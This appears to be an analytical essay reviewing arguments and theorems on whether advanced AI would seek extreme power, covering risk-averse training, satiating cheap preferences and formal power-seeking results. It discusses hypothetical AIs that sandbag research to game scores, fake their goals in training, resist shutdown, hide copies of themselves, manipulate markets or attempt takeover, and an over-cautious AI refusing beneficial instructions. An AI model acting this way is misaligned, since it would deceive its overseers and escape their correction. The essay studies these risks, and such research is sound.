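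Developers could instead give a system what it wants, if that takes few resources. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that refusing to satisfy such preferences creates a needless conflict. He proposes satisfying them as long as nobody catches the system behaving dangerously, provided this doesn't make it less useful or give it more ambitious unintended goals. His main example is an AI that can't yet disempower its developers and largely wants to help, but also wants to score well. That desire makes its safety research sloppy, because the AI looks for ways to get a high score without doing the work properly. If developers satisfied the desire, the AI might concentrate on the research. Mallen still thinks developers should first try to avoid unintended motivations altogether.

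This approach can fail if the system also wants something that takes a lot of resources to satisfy. Thornley and MacAskill discuss rewarding AIs with points, a score that the developers control and can raise using almost no resources. But an AI that cared about points might also care about paperclips, and it could attempt a takeover to get more paperclips however many points it had.

Such a goal could be very hard to notice. Suppose the agent with the saturating goal also gets a value of 0.000001 from each unit of resources. With moderate resources, the extra value raises its total only from 0.990099 to 0.990100. With extreme resources, the extra value raises the total from almost 1 to almost 2, so the extra goal contributes about as much value as everything else the agent wants. An agent like this could behave for years as if it were easily satisfied and still have a strong reason to want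 extreme resources.

### Caring less about the future

Much of the value of extreme power lies in keeping it for a long time. An agent that discounts the future, counting benefits for less the later they come, has less reason to want that. A comment on GreaterWrong, *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, proposes giving an AI a goal that is both cheap and heavily discounted. The AI would want there to be a tungsten cube on a particular person's desk, with a discount rate of about 21 percent a year:

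utility = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) × C(t) dt

Here t is the time in years, and C(t) is 1 when the cube is on the desk and 0 when it isn't. The commenter chose the rate so that half of all possible utility comes in the first three years. The value halves every three years, so everything after the thirtieth year is worth about a thousandth of the total. Controlling the desk for the next billion years would add very little to what the AI could get if somebody left the cube there. The commenter concedes that AIs will crave reward anyway, so it may be better to strengthen that craving than to add another.

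Discounting makes much less difference to a linear goal. An agent that wanted as many digits of pi as possible and discounted the future at the same rate would still want a million computers rather than one, and it would want them soon. If it had to spend three years acquiring them and calculated nothing in the meantime, the delay would halve the value of a millionfold gain, which would still leave a 500,000-fold gain. Impatience might keep the AI with the cube from attempting a takeover, but it probably wouldn't stop the one calculating pi.

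### Preferring a safe gain to a big gamble

Someone who is risk-averse about money might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Thornley and MacAskill want AI companies to train their systems to be risk-averse about resources in general, whatever else the systems want. They think risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world.

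They recommend a particular kind called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. An agent with CARA has this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth and α measures how risk-averse it is. Thornley and MacAskill mostly use α = 0.01 per dollar. With that value, $100 gives the agent a utility of about 0.63 and $1,000 gives it about 0.99995. This curve also saturates, since even the whole universe can give the agent a utility of at most 1.

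In their main example, an AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it enormous resources and a 50 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. People have offered to pay it x dollars for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that they will keep their word. Cooperation is the better option if:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true when x is greater than 100 × ln 51, or about 393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts later payments at 10 percent a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with a linear utility function would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain that people would pay.

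The AI could be much less risk-averse than this and still be fairly cheap to satisfy. With α = 0.000001, the payment in the same example would be around $3.9 million. Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal. Given a choice between a 51 percent chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99 percent chance of getting $10 by stealing, an AI with α = 0.01 cooperates, but an extremely risk-averse one steals.

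The example depends heavily on the extra percentage point. If the AI thought its rebellion had a 52 percent chance of success, no payment would be large enough, because a 51 percent chance of even an unlimited payment has an expected utility of only 0.51. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal wouldn't restrain an AI powerful enough to be almost certain of winning. They hope to make deals with earlier systems that are less sure of winning.

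An agent with a saturating goal, such as making 32 paperclips, hardly cares how much it gets beyond a certain point, so it cares mainly about the probability of getting enough. If its moderate resources are secure, it has almost no reason to want extreme ones. But it might want extreme power to protect those resources if they depend on people it doesn't trust.

Caution about bad outcomes can cause trouble too. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good, because of a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

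Thornley and MacAskill can't see what would make a clever AI abandon its preference for a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe, though they agree that the preference seems unwise. An agent with CARA maximizes expected utility, so nobody can take its money by leading it through a cycle of choices, as in Omohundro's example of the three cities. Repeated bets wouldn't change its mind either. If it would turn down each of a hundred independent bets on its own, it would also turn down all of them together, whereas many people who would turn down a single bet would accept a hundred like it because they expect the wins and losses to average out.

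An agent's circumstances can also affect its attitude to risk. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) study agents that have to stop acting once their resources run out. They find that this threat can change how a rational agent behaves, and can make its incentives diverge from the aims of the person it works for. An agent's final goal therefore doesn't fully determine how it will gamble with resources. A system that can no longer act once its budget reaches zero has a reason to care about its budget even if its task is small.

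### Can training make a model risk-averse?

Researchers have begun to test this on language models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey, Thornley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained models to be cautious in low-stakes gambles, and that some of the caution carried over to gambles for astronomical sums. Dhoot and colleagues tried describing a character instead of giving examples of the right choices.

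They wrote several short first-person descriptions, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included the CARA formula with α = 0.01. They gave a description to one copy of a model, the teacher. A second copy answered questions without seeing the description, and they trained it toward answers the teacher would have been likely to give. The training questions covered 960 open-ended situations, on subjects like personal finance and grant-making. None used the format of the main test, a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

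One of the test questions tells the model to imagine that it has $70,000 in the bank and offers it these options:

- an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing $70,000
- a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22 percent chance of losing $70,000

The second option is worth about 48 times as much on average. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and α = 0.01 still picks the first, because the chance of losing everything is lower with that option.

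The results varied a lot between the four models tested, which were two sizes each of Gemma and Qwen, both families of openly available language models. All four made cautious choices when given the description. After training, the Gemma models did about as well without the description as the teacher did with it, while the Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions.

When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average. Models trained directly on the menu questions did so only 46 to 57 percent of the time. But for Gemma, the models trained on the menu questions did at least as well as the ones trained on the character.

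Some of the failures suggest that the models had learned something narrower than risk aversion. When Dhoot and colleagues let the models divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained on menus often bet the whole budget on the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model made the opposite mistake and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right *degree* of risk aversion.

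The training also made all four models favor short-term reward more, which nobody had intended. That might make long-term power less attractive to them, but it also shows that training one preference can change others. The measured changes in power-seeking were small.

The experiments make it plausible that developers can influence a model's attitude to risk. They give much weaker evidence about takeover, because the models answered hypothetical questions and had no real power to gain. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training a system on gambles for less than $1,000 and testing it on gambles for up to $100,000. They acknowledge that a $100,000 gamble is still hugely different from a real chance of ruling the world, and nobody can safely train a system on such a chance.

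Even if training makes an AI cautious, it might not have the effect its designers want. In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter worries that a misaligned system trained this way might become cautious about everything, including making deals with people.

### Which goals advanced AI is likely to have

Sharadin grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI with an open-ended goal would have a reason to acquire extreme resources. (He ultimately doubts this, because *having* them could help even if *pursuing* them didn't.) But he replies that nobody has shown open-ended goals to be common, as he does about dangerous goals in general.

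Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect AIs to have open-ended goals because of developers' incentives, an argument they credit to Carlsmith and to Chan and colleagues (2023). Their example of an open-ended goal is maximizing pleasure without limit in space or time, as opposed to having fun tonight.

People can clearly make money from AI systems that can carry out large projects. Thornley and MacAskill expect people to instruct AIs to make scientific discoveries, invent technologies and run businesses, and they think these activities require caring about what happens beyond the immediate future. They also expect training to reinforce the habit of acquiring resources, because many training tasks will require it.

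But a long-term goal doesn't have to be open-ended. An AI could take five years to build a bridge and then be finished. Running a business supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument better, since a company that makes a billion dollars this year usually wants to make more next year. Crawford points out that a real paperclip factory would be trying to make a profit and wouldn't want to flood the market with paperclips, but profit has no natural limit either. A concern for return on investment would stop an AI from using vast resources for a tiny gain, but not from seizing power if that offered an excellent return.

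The goals a system ends up with can also differ from the goals its developers want it to have, and incentives directly explain only the developers' wishes. The argument therefore also has to assume that training a system for open-ended work tends to produce open-ended goals even when the training goes wrong. This seems plausible, because a system that stopped trying after a certain amount of progress would probably do badly in such training. But a system could also do well by wanting to finish each task it was given, or to get a high score on it, and such goals can be bounded.

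Another argument for the claim that dangerous goals are common relies on counting them. As Thornley and MacAskill describe it, an AI that understands its situation and has a long-term goal can do well in training by pretending to have the goal its developers want, so that they deploy it. Its real goal could be to maximize the number of paperclips, staples, pens, or any of an enormous number of other things. There is only about one way to have the intended goal, so, on this argument, the AI is more likely to have one of the others.

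The examples on the list are all open-ended, but a list of bounded goals would be just as easy to write, with 32 paperclips, then 33, and so on. An AI that only wanted to have fun tonight would have little reason to pretend for the sake of the future, so the argument may show that most systems that pretend would have long-term goals, but not that most systems would have them. Thornley and MacAskill say there are reasons to doubt counting arguments in general, and that even an AI that wanted endless paperclips could be safe to deal with if it were sufficiently risk-averse.

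Sharadin is right that nobody has shown that open-ended goals are common, but the incentives give some reason to expect them, especially in systems that run businesses or do open-ended research.

An AI's behavior at ordinary stakes may not show how much more it would gain from extreme resources than from moderate ones. An AI with α = 0.000001 is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so in small gambles it looks like an agent with a linear goal. But it would still prefer a 51 percent chance of about $4 million to a 50 percent chance of the universe.

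## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

How much an agent would gain from extreme resources depends on its goal, and nobody knows which goals advanced AI systems will have. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by proving results that hold for most goals, using exact definitions of "power" and "most". To support the argument for catastrophe, such a proof would have to show that extreme power serves most goals better than moderate power does, and by enough to justify the effort of getting it.

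### Two rooms and an off switch

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward). The world has a finite number of possible states. At each step the agent picks an action, then moves to another state or stays where it is. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Each state carries a reward, and later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for every step of delay, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest total reward.

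In the theorems' main example, an agent's first move is to go into the left room, go into the right room, or shut down, and it can never undo that choice. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. The left room also has two spots, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If it steps onto the other, it has to step off straight away.

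The right room seems to offer the most options, and shutdown the fewest. Turner and colleagues capture this with a measure of power:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could earn starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient. On this definition, a state has a lot of power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

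Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. An agent in the right room can settle in the better of two spots, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. In the left room, a very patient agent has a power of only 7/12, or about 0.58, because it can't stay in one of the two spots there. If that spot has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

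### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues didn't want their results to depend on the rewards being random numbers. So they start with any reward function at all and shuffle it in every possible way, giving the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one they start with, at least as many of the shuffled versions support the claim as oppose it. Two of their theorems, slightly simplified, are:

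- If the futures open to an agent in state s include a copy of the futures open to it in state s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions.
- If action a leads to a region whose futures include a copy of those that action b leads to, and the agent has no other way into either region, then a is at least as good a choice as b for most reward functions.

One set of futures includes a copy of another if, after relabeling the states, every future in the second set matches one in the first. For example, the agent can do everything in the right room that it can do in the left room, and it can also stay in either spot.

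The proofs work by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes going left better than going right. If you swap the rewards in the left room with the matching rewards in the right room, going right becomes better. So every shuffled version that favors left has its own partner that favors right, which means at least as many versions favor right as favor left.

In Thorstad's example, shutdown is worth 3 to the agent, both spots in the left room are worth 2, and both spots in the right room are worth 1. This agent shuts itself down. But if you swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it goes right, and if you swap the 3 with the 2 assigned to the left-room spot where it can stay, it goes left.

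To show that agents avoid shutdown, Turner and colleagues use a related theorem about agents so patient that they care only about their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent avoids getting stuck in any particular state. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, it goes right about 47 percent of the time, left 29 percent, and shuts down 24 percent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves that at least three quarters of the shuffled versions of any reward function favor avoiding shutdown in this example, up from the half that the earlier theorem guaranteed. The share could be much higher in a richer world. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

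### More options, smaller gains

These theorems count how many goals favor having more options, but they don't measure how much those goals gain. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a patient agent can choose one of n states to stay in forever, its power is n/(n + 1):

| Lasting options | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.999001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

Suppose an agent can choose between a moderate position with a thousand lasting options and an extreme position with a million different ones. For 99.9 percent of these random goals, the best state is in the extreme position, so the agent would choose that position if both were equally easy to reach. But on average it gains only about 0.001 by doing so.

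Now suppose that trying for the extreme position carries a 1 percent risk of shutdown. Let M be the best reward in the moderate position and S the reward for being shut down. The extreme position offers a reward of almost exactly 1, so it is worth trying for if:

1 − M > 0.01 × (1 − S)

M is the highest of a thousand random numbers, so it is usually very close to 1, and the inequality is true only about 10 percent of the time. A 1 percent risk therefore cuts the share of goals that favor extreme power from 99.9 percent to about 10 percent.

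The result is very different for goals that are hard to satisfy. Suppose one state is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing. In 99.9 percent of shuffles, that state is in the extreme position, and the agent would accept almost any risk to get there. The shuffling theorems treat both kinds of goal alike, although only the hard-to-satisfy kind gives most agents a strong reason to seek extreme power. This is the same difference as between the saturating and linear goals, and shuffling can't remove it because shuffling only changes which states get which rewards.

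An agent can also do better by choosing less power. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can move either to a position with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. The position with more power gives access to everything the other one does, but for two thirds of random goals, the agent still does better in the position with less power. If it already knows what it wants and can get it from there, moving to the position with more options only delays it.

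### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad goes further and argues that the results give little support to the claim that agents will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe needs.

Thorstad objects that the theorems are mostly about a different claim. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, it would presumably resist being switched off, which would help explain why people couldn't stop it. But its resistance wouldn't explain why it wanted to disempower anyone in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower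 others. Thorstad adds that an agent can seek power in their sense for a benign reason, such as wanting to be in the best position to save the whales.

The best reply is that the off switch already creates a conflict, because an AI can't be sure of staying on if people can turn it off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney discusses when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking it from the others. But if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one of them could be sure of getting his choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. An AI whose goals conflicted with ours would be in a similar position.

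This gives the AI a reason to take some power from people, but not necessarily all of it. Hiding a copy of itself on a computer nobody knows about might be enough. To use the theorem to argue for takeover, defenders would have to show that the futures open to an AI that had disempowered humanity include a copy of those open to an AI that hadn't. That might be true, but in a world without people, an AI would also lose all the options that involve them. So Thorstad is right that the theorem leaves out the most important step.

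### Would the same agents go to Dreamland?

Thorstad also argues that if the theorem did reveal a threat, we could easily fix it by replacing the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland and telling AI systems about it. Dreamland is a large network of states. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave, and each state could be something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures include copies of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favor going there.

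A natural objection to this result is that an intelligent agent would realize that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and wouldn't care how many there were. Thorstad sympathizes with this objection, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If a thousand Dreamland states are no more attractive than one shutdown state, then a large number of states doesn't show that an option is attractive in other cases either.

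A defender should probably accept this and argue from goals instead. An agent that wants to make paperclips gets none in Dreamland or when it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both. The same is true of most goals that concern the outside world. I think this answers the Dreamland example well, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was interesting because it seemed not to need such an assumption.

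### What a shuffled goal says about a real agent

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more shuffled versions of his goals in which he does something terrible, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous.

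He thinks the same could be true of an AI. If it can learn about morality even moderately well, and its training is reasonably good, it could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. It would then not matter how many reward functions assign a higher value to disempowering humanity.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a fair reply if training often misses its target and could miss in almost any direction. Their model can't show whether it does, because it doesn't include any training.

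Later theorems are meant to apply to more realistic systems. Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal, and that the real world isn't fully observable. They show that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. It is enough for their way of making decisions to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some setting would redirect it toward different outcomes. A taxi driver is retargetable, even if he often takes the wrong turn, because a different address will send him somewhere else. If far more addresses are north of the river than south of it, most addresses will take him north.

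This makes the theorem apply to many more kinds of agent, but it doesn't show which setting people will choose. For a trained system, changing the setting might mean retraining it with different rewards, so the result describes a range of systems that people could have trained. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) is another follow-up, and Thorstad includes it among the theorems he examines in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He expects many of his objections to apply to theorems that extend the original model.

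An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources more directly. But Tarsney points out that they assume a world divided into separate regions, with particular rules for how resources in one region produce more resources at the next step. Their theorem therefore gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

### Desires drawn at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a perfectly rational agent and assigns every way the world could turn out a random number for how much the agent wants it. On average, the number is the same for every world, and it is equally likely to fall above or below that average. Learning how much the agent wants one world gives no information about how much it wants any other.

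Under these conditions, if you describe any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is just as likely to prefer one as the other. One option could be making a cup of tea, and the other could be conquering the Earth. If there are more than two options, though, their chances of being the best can differ. Gallow shows that, if the random numbers follow a normal distribution, options that leave less to chance are more likely to come out on top. He measures this by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root:

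‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

This number is 1 for an option with a guaranteed outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes, and 0.1 for a gamble among a hundred equally likely outcomes. An option with many possible outcomes usually has about average value, because the good and bad ones cancel out. An option with a guaranteed outcome is more likely to be excellent or terrible, so it is more likely to be the best or the worst option available.

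Gallow also finds a bias toward having more choices later. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favorite, so it will pass up that prize 90 percent of the time. A similar argument gives the agent a bias against changing its desires. If it keeps them, it can later pick whichever of two outcomes it prefers, but if it changes them, it will choose by its new desires instead. In the simplest version, with all the values drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

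He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that an option can lead to more choices later and still put the agent's survival at risk. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because more plans begin with playing a round.

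It is also unclear which way these biases would push an agent that was considering whether to eliminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. The agent might also have fewer choices to make once they were gone. Even a clear bias towards eliminating humanity wouldn't make that choice likely. Gallow says that if you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't pick either.

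### Does the result cover more than single choices?

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that instrumental convergence is about putting yourself in a better position for later, which a result about a single choice can't capture. Gallow replied that his results extend to sequences of choices, because an agent that sticks to its plans can treat each complete plan as a single option. Given any two such plans, each is still equally likely to be the better one.

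The commenter answered that this compares individual plans, while instrumental convergence is a claim about the best plan. Suppose an agent can either make a million small changes to the world, or spend the first step improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. If we pick one plan of each kind, each may be equally likely to be the better one. But for almost every goal, the best plan overall could still begin with improving technology.

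The commenter is right about what needs to be compared, and Gallow said he didn't know what random desires would favor in this example. The answer depends on whether the values of different worlds are independent, as he assumes. If every possible history of the world has its own random value, larger changes don't help much. They lead to different histories, but not more of them, and each is as likely as any other to be the best. Larger changes become useful if similar histories have similar values, because an agent that can make only small changes can then reach only histories that are about equally good.

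Other commenters objected to the independence assumption because, under real goals, similar outcomes are usually about equally good. Someone who wants a garden with a thousand roses, for example, would probably also be pleased with 999. So Gallow's results probably understate how useful power is, but they do show that its usefulness depends on the structure of goals and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

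### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney tries to identify what is true about convergence without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step. He represents an agent's situation as a tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, until the agent reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

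He then imagines a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility with randomly generated goals. He makes three assumptions about how its goals are generated. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of goals is. No range of possible utilities has a probability of zero. And the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally.

There are several ways for one range of lotteries to be wider than another. Tarsney considers four, and proves how a random agent would choose between positions A and B in each case:

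| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: A offers every lottery that B does, and others | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority: A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion: A offers a relabeled copy of B's lotteries, and others | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority: A extends a relabeled copy of B's range in every direction | It is more likely to choose A |

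The proof for interiority starts with the best lottery that the agent could get in position B. Since the agent cares about something, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one would improve that lottery. Position A extends the range of available lotteries in every direction, so it offers the slightly better one. More money might extend the range in this way if it gave an agent a better chance of achieving whatever it wanted.

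Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because the additional lotteries may be useless. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. One gives the same outcomes probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other makes the second outcome even more likely. Going down gives more options, but only agents that prefer the second outcome to the first will want them, so half of random agents go up and half go down.

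Gallow says the usefulness of power can become a tautology if you define power as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up. Tarsney's definition of power doesn't depend on what the agent wants, but he admits that his first two results are fairly elementary. He thinks they matter because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will also give something up or take some risk to reach it. The results also cover several of Bostrom's instrumental goals, including gaining information and staying alive. An agent can always ignore free information, so getting it removes no options. A living agent can also do nothing, which Tarsney suggests would give it roughly the same lottery over outcomes as being dead.

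Tarsney finds that survival is useful and Gallow doesn't because they make different assumptions about what an agent gives up by staying alive. Tarsney assumes that it can stay alive and still get what it would have got by dying. Gallow allows for an agent that would rather be dead than idle, so he treats being dead and being idle as different outcomes. If every choice leads to its own set of outcomes, no position can include all the lotteries of another. Tarsney accepts that his assumption is an idealization.

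### When power can't rank the options

Even without that problem, most real choices give you some options and take away others. A scholarship to study medicine and a place in an orchestra each give you abilities that the other doesn't. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every position by how much power it gives in such a way that random agents always tend to choose the higher-ranked one.

He does this with a choice between two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, the choice works as follows. The power to *exclude* lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving a 1 in 9 chance of each of the others. The power to *boost* lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance of each of the others. The expected utilities depend on how easily the agent is pleased:

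| Agent | Power to exclude | Power to boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the power to exclude the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants the power to boost the one good outcome. Neither power is greater in general. To predict which one a random agent will choose, you have to know whether agents of its kind tend to be easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's assumptions leave that open.

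This seriously limits what anyone can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. It also suggests that asking whether an AI would seek "more power" can be misleading. An AI might want strong protection against interference but very little influence over anything else, and there may be no fact about whether that is more power than a seat on a large company's board provides.

### Near-absolute power

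The problem of ranking doesn't arise for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every lottery that any other position could offer, so an agent that maximizes expected utility can't prefer another position to it, and will usually prefer it to its current position. Nobody can have absolute power in practice, but small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to their value, so *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive.

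This matters to the dispute over extreme and moderate amounts of power because it supplies the comparison that Sharadin found missing from Bostrom's argument. On Tarsney's account, extreme power is often easier to defend as a universal means than moderate power. Two moderate positions may be impossible to rank without knowing the agent's goals, but near-absolute power is better than, or nearly as good as, any other option. If an AI could freely choose between a moderate position and control of the world, Tarsney's argument implies that it would have a reason to take control under a very wide range of goals.

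For easy goals like Sharadin's stick of gum, that reason would still be very weak or absent. The goal of being middle-class is a less obvious case. An agent with absolute power could use it to arrange a middle-class life for itself, so the goal doesn't conflict with having the power. But if the agent wants to have lived modestly all along, seizing power would conflict with its goal, because no amount of power could change its past.

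Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so a weaker tendency toward power could remain. That assumption of ignorance would not hold for developers who managed to train an aversion to power into a system.

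Tarsney's result also concerns the value of *having* near-absolute power, and a real AI would have to get it first. The chance of success it would need for the attempt to be worthwhile depends on how well it could do with moderate resources, as with the saturating and linear goals. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out how likely an agent is to seek power when success is uncertain and failure would leave it much worse off. That would require assumptions about both the agent's goals and its situation.

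He says his result would be most useful for predicting the behavior of an AI so capable that it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most goals would make that power tempting, unless the AI already expects to do very well without it or getting it would require very large sacrifices or risks. But future AIs might live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are nowhere near absolute power and trying to get more power is dangerous. Convergence would then be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

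## Whether specialised means serve a goal better than general power

Even if near-absolute power would help with almost any goal, an agent would first have to acquire it, which takes time it could use to work on the goal directly. This worry about specialization is part of the objection that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung try to answer.

"Specialization" can refer to two claims here. The first is that an agent does better by working on its goal directly than by gathering money, computers and influence first. For example, a novelist who wants to finish a book by spring should probably write it rather than start a publishing house. The second is that if systems made for narrow tasks outperform general agents, companies will mostly build narrow ones, and fewer agents will exist that have any reason to seek power.

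Either claim could be true without the other. Omohundro's chess robot only plays chess, but it still has a use for more computers. A general agent with a report to finish by this evening may do best to write the report without seeking power first. The claim about narrow systems shows at most that nobody is likely to build an AGI. It can't show that an AGI wouldn't seek power, since an AGI is general by definition.

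### Services instead of agents

Drexler (2019) argues at length for narrow systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictures advanced AI as something like an economy, in which many systems each provide a service, such as translating books or designing spacecraft. Earlier writers had mostly pictured a single mind with a goal. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection could learn to do anything a general agent could. Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does for them, and that if services can provide all of that, the practical incentives to build self-improving general agents are "surprisingly weak".

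He also finds it implausible, on engineering grounds, that training one undifferentiated system on everything is the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving. Even a driving system benefits from components trained on other settings. Children chase balls more often in playgrounds than on roads, so a model of human behavior trained on many settings will predict their behavior better than one trained only on traffic.

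Part of the report also supports working directly on a goal. Drexler accepts the orthogonality thesis and points out that it allows a superintelligent system to have a very small goal. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has been given. Acquiring resources for the long term would waste effort without serving that goal. Developers who optimize a system for such a task will tend to remove the wasted planning, and Drexler writes that the resulting components will have no spare time to think about world domination.

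This argument is good for short tasks with tightly limited resources. It is weaker for a system whose developers reward only results and allow unlimited computing time, because its training then doesn't penalize indirect approaches.

Drexler still thinks people will probably build AGI unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to and good AI services would make it easier. He considers adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem. In one of his examples, a learning system with internet access has the objective of moving money into certain accounts. It could bet that a price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make the bet pay off. General agents may add little value for society as a whole, but a person who wants to get rich could still have a strong incentive to build one like this.

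### Why universities have majors

*Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is a podcast interview with Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He makes the claim about narrow systems more tentatively. He notes that universities teach particular subjects rather than making students generally smarter and then assigning them whatever needs doing, which suggests that specialization is useful. He also finds it harder to imagine a system with a narrow job trying to take over the world.

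He says the analogy should change anyone's mind only "a really tiny bit", and that he isn't sure how much he believes the conclusion. Human brains can't get much bigger, but developers can keep scaling up neural networks. He would also worry about a group of specialized systems that started pursuing a goal together, though people could at least monitor the messages between them.

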